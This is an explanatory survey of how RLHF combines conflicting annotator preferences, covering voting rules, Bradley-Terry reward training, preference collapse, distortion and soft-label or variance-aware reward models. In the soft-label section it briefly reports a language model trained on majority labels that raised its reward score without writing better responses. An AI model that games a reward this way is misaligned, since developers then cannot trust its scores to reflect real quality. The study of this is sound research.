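Ranked pairs has to skip a result when the majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose four of nine annotators rank red, blue, green; two rank blue, green, red; and three rank green, red, blue. Red beats blue by 7–2, blue beats green by 6–3, and green beats red by 5–4. The rule accepts the first two results and skips the third, which gives red, blue, green. The five annotators who prefer green to red are overruled because their majority was the narrowest.

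When there is a true ranking to find, Kemeny's rule also gives the most likely one under the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less probable with each pair it puts in the wrong order (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026, *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*). Computing it is NP-hard, so the work can grow enormously with the number of options. That matters little for annotation, since nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders.

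Borda, Copeland and Kemeny agree when the majorities meet a condition given by Le Caillec and colleagues. If blue beats red and red beats green, blue must beat green by at least the larger of those two margins. Here, red beats green 5–0 but blue beats green only 3–2, so the condition fails and Borda can give a different result.

### Compromise or majority choice

If blue wins, three annotators get their first choice and two get their last. If red wins, two get their first choice and three get their second. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over ones that a narrower majority prefers. Borda is usually criticised for rewarding bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider red the wrong result because most annotators ranked blue first.

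The rankings don't show how much each annotator likes or dislikes a response, so they aren't enough to tell whether red is a good compromise. If the three blue supporters like red almost as much, and the other two strongly dislike blue, it is. But the three might dislike both red and green, in which case the Borda winner is a response that most of the panel dislikes.

Borda treats a larger gap in the ranking as a stronger preference. Two annotators put green between red and blue, so each of them adds two points to red's lead over blue, while each blue supporter takes away only one. Without green, blue wins 3–2, although nobody has changed their mind about red or blue. This violates independence and means the winner can depend on a response that nobody put first.

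A developer may choose between these outcomes without realising it. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, a reward model trained on all the votes ranks responses in Borda order, while one trained on majority labels ranks them in Copeland order. In this example, storing only the majority label for each pair would change the highest-scoring response from red to blue.

### One outlying ranking

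Suppose one of the blue supporters reads the instructions backwards and submits green, red, blue.

| Rule | Original result | Result with one ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | red 7, blue 6, green 2 | red 7, blue 4, green 4 |
| Copeland | blue, red, green | red, green, blue |
| Kemeny | blue, red, green | red, green, blue |
| Ranked pairs | blue, red, green | red, green, blue |

Blue falls from first to last under the three majority-based rules because it had won each comparison by a single vote. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) finds a similar pattern for Kemeny's rule in general. A small change in the data can reverse the whole ranking when people are almost indifferent between the options, but it takes a large change to alter the result when they nearly all agree.

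When there are many options, one annotator can change the Borda winner even if all the others agree. Suppose four of five annotators rank ten responses with A first and B second, while the fifth puts B first and A last. A gets 4 × 9 = 36 points and B gets 4 × 8 + 9 = 41, so B wins. Under the other three rules A wins easily, because the fifth annotator has only one vote on each pair. Under Borda, that annotator gives B nine more points than A, enough to offset nine annotators who rank B directly below A. A careless annotator, a sincere one with an unusual view, and one who puts A last only to help B all have the same influence.

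One remedy is to discard outlying rankings before counting. *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (2022) describes a trimmed Borda count that keeps only rankings close enough to the rest. In the ten-response example, this could remove the fifth ranking and restore A, but in the original colour example it could remove a minority view. A red supporter's ranking differs from the panel's five rankings on 1.2 pairs on average, and a blue supporter's on 0.8. A cutoff between these values would discard both red supporters' rankings. Blue, their last choice, would then win by 6 points to 3, instead of the compromise chosen by the ordinary Borda count.

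### Near-copies of a response

Suppose the original five annotators also rank a navy response, and everyone puts it directly below blue. First place is now worth 3 points. Blue gets 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11 points and red gets 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9, so Borda's winner changes from red to blue. If the extra response were instead crimson, ranked directly below red by everyone, red would win by 12 to 9. A near-copy helps the original because it gives the original another response to beat. The effect is smaller if annotators are indifferent between the original and its copies, and blue would then need three copies to get ahead of red on average.

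Language models often write the same answer in several ways, so this problem is more likely in annotation than in an election. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions depends partly on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses. A rule that is sensitive to copies can therefore produce an apparent preference that is really a result of the sampling.

Adding the navy response doesn't change the result under Copeland's rule, Kemeny's rule or ranked pairs, because blue still beats every other option. But copies can change the result under Copeland's rule when there is a cycle. In the three-annotator cycle above, each colour has one point. If everyone ranks a lime response, a copy of green, directly below green, then green and blue both beat lime and rise to two points. Red stays at one, so blue moves ahead of it. Ranked pairs avoids this problem, which is one reason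 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed it in 1987.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies of responses. Their example uses the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original data scored romance highest, but one trained on data with added near-copies scored art highest.

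Their remedy gives each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. In their example, points in three corners of a square have weights of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. After a fourth point is added next to one of the 37.5% points, those two together have 42%, and the others have 34% and 24%. With this weighting, the average scores for food, art and romance stayed roughly the same when the copies were added. The test used one prompt and no human annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues don't claim to know how often copies cause trouble in practice. The method also depends on a numerical measure of similarity, which may rate two responses as near-copies even if people care about the difference.

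### How OpenAssistant merged rankings

OpenAssistant was an early attempt to build an open alternative to the private datasets behind ChatGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and rated messages in 35 languages. Volunteers saw several replies to the same message and dragged them into order. They were instructed to put accuracy and helpfulness first and to disregard length and their own beliefs. They were also instructed to rank a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above an incorrect one.

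Kilcher and colleagues considered individual rankings too variable to use alone, so they merged them by ranked pairs. In their example, two volunteers rank A, B, C and one ranks B, A, C. All three prefer both A and B to C, so the rule accepts those results first. It then accepts A over B, which has a 2–1 majority. The method builds the final order by repeatedly taking the response that no remaining response beats, which gives A, B, C.

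To train a reward model, they split the merged ranking back into pairs: A over B, A over C and B over C. As with majority labels, all three pairs look equally certain, even though one volunteer disagreed with ranking A over B.

The choice of ranked pairs probably mattered less than it seems. The published settings required three rankings and allowed at most two replies to a message, although the settings varied during the project. With two replies, ranked pairs is the same as majority voting. With three replies and three volunteers, any cycle consists of three 2–1 results, because a unanimous preference on one pair would rule the cycle out. Ranked pairs then has no narrowest majority to skip, so an arbitrary tie-break decides the order.

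### Maximal lotteries

Another response to a cycle is to choose at random. A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability such that no other lottery beats it in an average majority vote. Let M be a table in which each entry is the number of people who prefer the row option to the column option, minus the number who prefer the reverse. A lottery p is maximal if

pᵀ M q ≥ 0 for every other lottery q

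In the three-annotator cycle, the maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third. In the nine-annotator cycle, the margins are unequal. Red beats blue by 5 votes, blue beats green by 3, and green beats red by 1. The maximal lottery gives green a probability of 5/9, red 3/9 and blue 1/9. Only three of the nine annotators put green first, but it gets the highest probability because it beats red, which beats blue by the largest margin.

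Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, compare voting rules as ways to rank AI systems, with each test acting as a voter. Their results for the rules discussed here are:

| Rule | Always chooses a Condorcet winner | Resists near-copies | If two groups choose the same winner, so does the merged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
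| Kemeny | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The condition in the last column would matter to a developer who collects rankings from two companies' panels and finds that both prefer the same response. No rule can satisfy both this condition and the first one without using randomness. Maximal lotteries also satisfy a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries, given some technical assumptions about how people compare gambles.

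When there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1 instead of dividing the probability between the majority and the minority. In the five-person example, the lottery always chooses blue, which is the last choice of two annotators. Drawing one annotator at random and using their first choice would produce red 40% of the time.

Language models already choose among responses at random, so the lottery can be a training target. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model by comparing its responses with those of a rival. It looks for a model π that does as well as possible against the strongest rival π′:

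max over π, min over π′, of Σ π(a) × P(a beats b) × π′(b), summed over all responses a and b

Here P(a beats b) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a to b. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is the maximal lottery if ties count as half a win for each side. Forced choices give the same solution, as long as people who are indifferent choose at random. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) adds that people prefer this model's responses to any other model's at least half the time. The method doesn't need a single score for each response, so it can represent a cycle.

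Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea by asking Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, for its favourite colour. They simulated 2,048 comparisons for each set of rankings. With the five-person rankings, standard RLHF made the model answer red almost every time, while a method related to Nash learning made it answer blue. When they removed green, RLHF also made it answer blue. In the three-annotator cycle, RLHF made it answer green, while the other method made it give each colour about a third of the time.

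This shows how the rules differ under favourable conditions. There were only three possible answers, and the researchers had turned off the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The Nash-type method took the vote shares directly from the data, whereas RLHF had to learn a reward model first. The penalty stays on in ordinary training, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) warns that whether the guarantees still hold depends on the form of such a penalty.

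## How reward-model training combines conflicting votes

A developer can keep every vote by storing each judgement as a separate training example instead of applying an aggregation rule first. If seven annotators prefer response A and three prefer B, the data contain seven examples where A wins and three where B wins. But the reward model must give each response a single score, so training still combines the votes, by a rule that follows from the training formula.

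### The voting rule inside the loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the data. Let r(a) be the score of response a, let p(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer a to b, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) be the Bradley-Terry curve. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the loss is

loss = −Σ p(a, b) × log σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over all ordered pairs of different responses

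A vote for a over b costs little if a scores well above b, and a lot if it scores well below. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b), summed over all other responses b

The left side is the model's expected number of wins for response *a* across its comparisons. The right side is the number of wins *a* actually received, counting each comparison as the share of annotators who voted for *a*. This equals *a*'s Borda count divided by the number of annotators. Training therefore matches each response's total, but the model's predictions for individual comparisons can be wrong.

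The scores therefore rank responses by Borda count. Crediting each response with half a win against itself adds ½ to both sides. The left side is then the same function for every response, F(t) = Σ σ(t − r(b)) over all b, evaluated at t = r(a). F increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for reward models trained on data from people with different preferences. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 as a way to score tournaments.

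In the earlier example, two of the five annotators rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. The Borda counts are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, or 1.4, 1.2 and 0.4 when divided by five. Solving the equations with these values gives red a score of 0.31, blue 0 and green −1.24.

| Comparison | Actual share of votes | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
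| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model gets the probability for every pair wrong, but each option's predicted wins add up to the same total as in the votes. For example, red wins 1.4 comparisons in the votes, 1 from its unanimous win over green and 0.4 against blue. The model also gives red 1.4, but splits it into 0.82 against green and 0.58 against blue. Because it underestimates red's win over green, it has to overestimate red's result against blue to reach the same total, so it predicts that red beats blue even though most annotators prefer blue.

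The result also depends on which pairs people compared. If nobody had compared red with green, the model could fit the other two votes exactly by scoring red and green each 0.41 below blue. Red would then tie with green, although all five annotators prefer red to green.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. In their example, the developer of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This hardly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the grant.

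Suppose showing the grant information makes 80% of customers lose 1 unit of well-being each and the other 20% gain 10 each, for an average gain of 1.2 units. The vote is still 80–20 against showing it, so the reward model scores it log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points lower than the alternative. A model trained by least squares on numerical ratings would instead learn the average and score it 1.2 points higher, as long as the ratings measured each person's gain on a common scale. Annotators' ratings may not do that, for the same reasons that stakes are hard to compare in a simple vote.

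### From a 70–30 vote to the trained model

With only two responses, the model can match the vote split exactly. If 70% of annotators prefer A, then σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.7, so A's reward exceeds B's by log(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

The language model then trains against these scores. In the standard set-up it maximises

average score − c × KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's responses have moved from those of the starting model, and c is the size of the penalty for moving. The solution is the formula given earlier, with β equal to 1/c. For two responses this means

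odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (7/3)^(1/c)

| Penalty c | Starting model writes A 50% of the time | Starts at 20% | Starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 37% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 58% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

With a neutral starting model, training reproduces the vote split only when the penalty is exactly 1. At 0.5 the majority's response appears 84% of the time, and at 0.1 the minority's response appears about once in 4,800 answers. The votes and the reward model are the same in every row. The starting model has a large effect when the penalty is strong, but very little when it is weak.

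Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. In their example, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the trained model might favour apples by 90% to 10%. They say this happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so a better reward model or more annotators would not prevent it.

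Preference collapse is welcome if the 30% merely overlooked a bug. If they prefer a different kind of story, it nearly eliminates that kind.

### Majority labels leave the gap without a limit

Now suppose the developer stores majority labels, and the panels are large enough that A wins every such pair. The loss is then −log σ(gap), which falls from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. The limit on the gap has to come from something other than the votes, such as the number of training steps, the structure of the model or an explicit penalty on large scores.

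The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues uses such a penalty, adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss, which guarantees that only one set of scores minimizes it. It also allows the two kinds of data to be compared.

| Penalty λ on large scores | Gap when trained on all votes | Gap when trained on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 3.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 | 5.8 |

When the reward model is trained on all the votes, the gap barely depends on λ, because the 30% minority votes reduce the gap if it grows too large. When it is trained on majority labels, the gap depends mostly on λ. A neutral language model trained with c = 1 would write A about 70% of the time in the middle column, but 98% and 99.7% of the time in the right-hand column.

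A related problem affects Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) reports that the scores implied by a DPO-trained model tend towards infinite size, which sometimes drives the probabilities of even the preferred responses towards zero. To prevent this, it proposes training the language model to match the scores of an explicit reward model.

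### Reward models trained both ways

On this reasoning, keeping every vote should make a reward model less confident about contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they trained one reward model on the majority labels and another on all the judgements, treating each judgement as a separate example. All the models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

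They then gave the models pairs that were not in the training data and recorded the probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher being preferred. This probability measures confidence, not accuracy, so it cannot be below 50%.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
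| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Annotators disagreed | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Some strongly preferred each response | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Keeping all the votes lowered the models' confidence on every kind of pair, but it hardly helped them distinguish contested pairs from those annotators agreed on. On MultiPref, the model trained on all votes was 67% confident when annotators agreed and 66% when they disagreed. Predictions were slightly more confident for pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses than for contested pairs in general, although a cautious model should be least certain about those pairs.

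Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard reward models favour one response even when annotators disagree. The evidence is stronger for MultiPref than for HelpSteer2, where the models' confidence was three or four points lower on contested pairs. They also trained HelpSteer2 models to predict each response's 1–5 rating directly. The gap between the two responses' predicted scores was about 15% smaller on contested pairs than on agreed ones (0.57 against 0.68 when trained on all the ratings), so these models captured some of the disagreement. The groups are also small, with 69 to 298 pairs in each.

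The result is consistent with the mathematics, which describes pairs whose votes were in the training data. For a new pair, the model must predict from the text alone how people would vote. If longer responses usually win, it will give a much longer response a higher score, whether everyone likes the extra length or people disagree about it. A single score per response cannot record that disagreement.

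The remaining difference in confidence also matters less once the language model trains against the scores. With a penalty of 0.1, a model that starts out neutral between two responses learns to give the favoured one 99.9% of the time, even if the reward model predicted only a 66% chance that it would be preferred.

### A unanimous preference can lose

The Borda result assumes that training can set each response's score freely. Real reward models have to score responses that nobody has judged, so they compute scores from features, which are numerical properties of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and training chooses the weights. They prove that Bradley-Terry training can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked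 one.

To illustrate their construction, suppose 70% of annotators value detail and warmth equally, while the other 30% dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.15 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.58 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vote is 70–30 on every pair, and the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. The reward model can produce exactly those scores with a weight of 0.58 on detail and 0 on warmth, even though most annotators want warmth and nobody objects to it.

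Response D is almost identical to C but has 0.01 less detail and 0.015 more warmth. The 70% prefer D to C because it gains more warmth than it loses detail, and the 30% prefer it because it has less detail. The reward model ranks D below C because its scores depend only on detail. Ge and colleagues include such near-copies in the training data, so the data contain the annotators' unanimous preference for D. But the difference between C and D is tiny, so ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss compared with errors on the large differences between A, B and C.

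The same example violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the majority results form one that the features can express. Here the 70% win every comparison, and equal weights on detail and warmth would reproduce their ranking.

Ge and colleagues prove that with linear scores, any rule that uses only the majority result on each pair must sometimes override a unanimous preference, whereas in ordinary voting Copeland's rule never does. They propose a rule that works with linear scores and never overrides a unanimous preference. It fills the ranking from the top, and for each position it tries the remaining responses in Copeland order and picks the first that linear scores can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference.

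These theorems show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Halpern and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the original proof, accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice. They also call the linear model a convenient special case, since developers often train the features along with the weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that this failure can still occur with a more flexible score, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or the output of a neural network with limits on its size and weights. They think the result matters most when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a handful of principles will agree on a pair of responses far more often than thousands of people will. A model could then prefer a response that is both less helpful and more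 harmful.

### One label per pair

RLHF works well even though reward learning violates these basic conditions. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because the data usually have a simpler structure than the theorems assume. In most datasets, at most one person labels each comparison, so the share of votes for a response on any labelled pair is either 0 or 1.

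When every p(a, b) is 0 or 1, the right side of the first-order condition is the number of other responses that a beats, which is its Copeland score. Training therefore ranks responses by Copeland's rule, and a response that beats every other one comes first. Majority labels are also 0 or 1, so Xiao and colleagues recommend them when several people judge each pair. They present this as both an explanation of RLHF's success and a justification for current practice.

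But the guarantee applies to the recorded labels and does not directly extend to the population. Xiao and colleagues define the majority on a pair as the side that won more than half of the recorded comparisons, so if a pair has only one label, the majority is one person's choice.

Suppose a large population has the same 40–60 split between the two rankings as the five-person example, and one randomly chosen person judges each pair. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of them with probability 0.6.

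- With probability 0.36, blue wins both of its comparisons and training ranks it first.
- With probability 0.40, red beats blue and training ranks red first.
- With probability 0.24, blue beats red but loses to green, and the labels form a cycle.

Blue is the Condorcet winner in the population, but red is more likely to be the Condorcet winner in the labels. Training follows the labels correctly in all three cases, so the theorem holds in each, but the population's majority gets its choice in only one. Using the majority vote of a five-person panel as each label raises blue's chance of winning both comparisons to 47%. The recorded majorities reliably match the population's only when the panels are large.

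Another difficulty with the one-label argument is that a reward model that learns general patterns will treat many separate comparisons as repeats of the same question. Suppose 1,000 different prompts each compare a short answer with a long one, one person labels each, and 70% of the labels favour the short answer. The model then learns a 70–30 preference about length, with a score gap of 0.85, much as if 1,000 people had voted on a single pair. Its scores would be closer to Borda order than to Copeland order. The proof of Xiao and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it lets training choose every response's score freely. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) also make this point in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. The positive result is compatible with the negative one of Ge and colleagues because the two describe different kinds of reward model.

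Xiao and colleagues propose a condition to protect subgroups, called group preference matching, and prove that RLHF fails it. This condition is separate from Copeland order, which they don't claim is fair to minorities.

### Restoring unanimity and majority preference

Two papers from 2026 look for ways to repair linear scores. Nasipuri and colleagues, writing in October, start from the fact that a weighted sum can't produce every ranking. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear score can only rank them in that order or its reverse, which leaves out four of the six possible rankings. They allow each response a small correction, called slack:

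score = weighted sum of features + slack for that response

A computer program then finds the smallest total slack that satisfies every unanimous and every majority preference. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break the cycle but keeps all the unanimous preferences.

The corrections apply only to responses in the data, so Nasipuri and colleagues developed a second method for scoring new ones, which adds a penalty for each preference that the weighted sum alone gets wrong. On a real dataset with individual annotators' labels, this method's linear scores violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than those from ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

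Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead. In the detail-and-warmth example, warmth lost its weight partly because of which responses the annotators happened to compare. Suppose instead that the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and are all the same size. Symmetry then makes the fitted weights proportional to an average of what the groups want. Scaled to length 1, the 70% want (0.71, 0.71) and the 30% want (−1, 0), so the average is

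0.7 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.3 × (−1, 0) = (0.19, 0.49)

Warmth now counts for two and a half times as much as detail, and D correctly scores above C. Such an average can't contradict a preference that every group shares. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity holds in this idealised setting, under some further assumptions. They suggest that developers could get closer to this setting by choosing comparisons more evenly, or by reweighting the loss so that overrepresented kinds of comparison count for less.

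The fitted score can still rank a pair of responses against the majority's preference. Suppose one response has 1 more unit of detail than another and 0.8 fewer units of warmth. The 70% prefer it, but its fitted score is 0.2 lower because the 30% dislike detail so much. It is debatable whether this is a defect, because strict majority consistency would give the 70% their way on every pair in this example, and the minority would have no influence on the rankings.

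In the November 2026 version of their paper, Hollender and Kraiczy claim only that a reweighted loss can enforce unanimity, and they prove that majority consistency can fail even with perfectly balanced comparisons. Some descriptions overstate this result. For example, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, credit them with showing that a reweighted loss can enforce both conditions.

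Dong and colleagues show that richer features can also make the fit worse. If the features can't distinguish two responses, the model must give them the same score, which loses information. But if the features distinguish every response, the model has to approximate every majority cycle in the data. Suppose three responses form a cycle, each beating the next by two votes to one. An exact fit would need each to score log 2 = 0.69 above the next, which is impossible in a cycle. The best fit scores all three equally, so it predicts 50% where the true share is 67%. In tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with a medium number of features.

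### Distortion

Borda order, Copeland order and unanimity all concern who prefers what. They don't measure how well off people end up. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, do this with a quantity called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility under the trained model, in the worst case

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that people could end up with a quarter of the well-being that a fully informed developer could have given them. Each user's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and users choose between two responses with some randomness:

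P(user prefers a to b) = σ(s × (utility of a − utility of b))

Here, s measures how closely a user's choices follow their utilities. When s is 5 and one response is worth 0.5 more to a user than the other, the user picks it 92% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable when each user makes only one comparison. Suppose 20% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.10. With s at 5, almost all of the first group choose A, and so do 38% of the second, because their preference against it is weak. A therefore wins half of its comparisons, and so does every other response, which is the same result we would see if all users were indifferent between the responses.

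Choosing A would give an average utility of 0.20, while any other response would give 0.08, but the results don't identify A. If there are many responses, a developer will almost certainly miss A and get about 40% of the best possible average, a distortion of 2.5. This is close to the exact lower bound of 2.53 that Gölz and colleagues prove for s = 5. For large s, the bound is roughly s/2.

| Method | No penalty for leaving the starting model | With a limit on leaving it |
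|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about s/2 | at least about s/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| Standard RLHF | between about s and a multiple of s² | can grow exponentially with s |

Nash learning therefore has the best possible guarantee. Standard RLHF does at most moderately worse when training can move the model any distance from its starting point. Training normally limits that distance, and RLHF's worst-case loss can then be enormous. DPO has the same bounds as RLHF in this analysis.

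Oko, Ulichney and colleagues responded to the exponential figure in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They trace it to a mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the starting model writes. A score reflects how a response fared against the alternatives in the comparison data, so it can be a poor guide to which of the starting model's responses to favour if those are quite different. Haghtalab worked on both papers.

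Oko and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme scores. In a typical case, its distortion is on the order of s × B, apart from slowly growing factors. B measures the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model, as the largest logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its frequency in the model. If no response is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is at most about 3. With no mismatch, the distortion is on the order of s, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss in its plain-language summary as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

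This makes the exponential result much less alarming for developers who collect comparisons of the starting model's own responses, but many don't. For example, the responses in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models, while NVIDIA used the resulting reward model to train just one. B would have to be measured for such data, because neither paper's bounds determine how large it is. The reply also covers only clipped scores, so it doesn't show that unclipped RLHF is equally safe.

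Asking each person more questions could reduce the loss itself. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in the pool and how common each type is. In the example above, a second comparison would show that the people who choose A over one alternative nearly always include some who choose it over all the others. How long an annotator takes to decide can also indicate how strongly they feel. Standard preference data often contain several judgements per person, but a reward model trained without annotator identities can't use the connection between those judgements.

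Even a distortion of 1 would guarantee only a good average. In the example, A is the best choice on average, but 80% of users get nothing from it.

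## Training on the spread of judgements instead of one label

One score per response can't show whether annotators agreed. Developers have three main ways to keep that information during training. They can train on each response's share of the vote, have the reward model predict a spread alongside each score, or give the model a separate output for each annotator.

| Method | Data it needs | What comes out |
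|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Vote counts for each item | One probability for each possible label |
| Mean and variance | Votes on pairs, ideally with strengths and ties | A score and a spread for each response |
| Per-annotator outputs | Annotators' identities and many judgements from each | A predicted judgement for each annotator |

Many of the tests used classification tasks, in which annotators label a single text as hateful or sexist, for example, and the results apply only partly to preference judgements.

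### Soft labels

Suppose three of five annotators prefer response A. A majority label records that A won, while a soft label records 60% for A and 40% for B. If q is the model's predicted probability that A wins, the cross-entropy losses are

majority label: loss = −log q
soft label: loss = −0.6 × log q − 0.4 × log(1 − q)

| Predicted chance that A wins | 60% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
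| Loss with the majority label | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Loss with the soft label | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 1.85 |

The soft-label loss is lowest at exactly 60%, whereas the majority-label loss has no such minimum.

The soft-label loss equals the average loss over the five judgements stored as separate examples. Zhang and colleagues therefore already tested soft labels when they trained reward models on all votes. Those models were about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones.

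In a Bradley-Terry reward model, a 60–40 soft label produces a score gap of 0.41 between the two responses. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that such a model can represent disagreement only by shrinking this gap. The gap would be the same whether all five annotators were nearly indifferent or three loved response A and two hated it.

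Fang and colleagues compared soft and majority labels on several preference datasets. With MultiPref, soft labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 75.9% to 71.7%, but raised it from 57.1% to 59.3% on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. With HelpSteer3-Preference, soft labels were slightly better on both. The difference was clearer when they trained a language model against the MultiPref reward models and had a stronger reward model grade the results. Soft labels preserved quality better, whereas with majority labels it soon fell because the language model learned to raise its score without writing better responses.

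Many datasets have only one vote per pair, so there are no shares to train on. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked a language model for ten simulated votes on each pair and used them to set a margin m, which runs from 0 for a 5–5 split to 1 for a unanimous vote:

loss = −log σ(score of winner − score of loser − m)

A larger margin pushes the two scores further apart. To test this, three people looked at 150 pairs and guessed how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between these guesses and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one right answer. This is weak evidence about how real people would vote, because the test is small and compares simulated votes with guesses about votes.

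### A mean and a variance for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model with two outputs per response, a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The chance that A beats B is then

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of votes. If both are 2, A wins 64%. The spread represents differences between people, or between the standards they apply, so it doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow.

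To check that the method detects such differences, they merged two sets of comparisons, one judged for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, without giving the model the criterion used for each comparison. The responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in reward in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the merged data.

The spread for an individual response is harder to learn. A 64% vote fits a gap of 1 between the two responses' means with standard deviations of 2, but also a gap of 0.25 with standard deviations of 0.5. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves the predicted votes unchanged. A developer could fix the overall scale by convention, so this ambiguity alone is not serious. A response often appears in only one comparison, which is a bigger problem because one vote share can't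 determine two means and two standard deviations. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the plain version of this model was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model.

Their remedy adds two labels per response, recording whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and 84% of people would place a response above the low bar and 50% above the high one. If their judgements follow a normal distribution, the low bar is one standard deviation below the mean and the high bar is at the mean, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.

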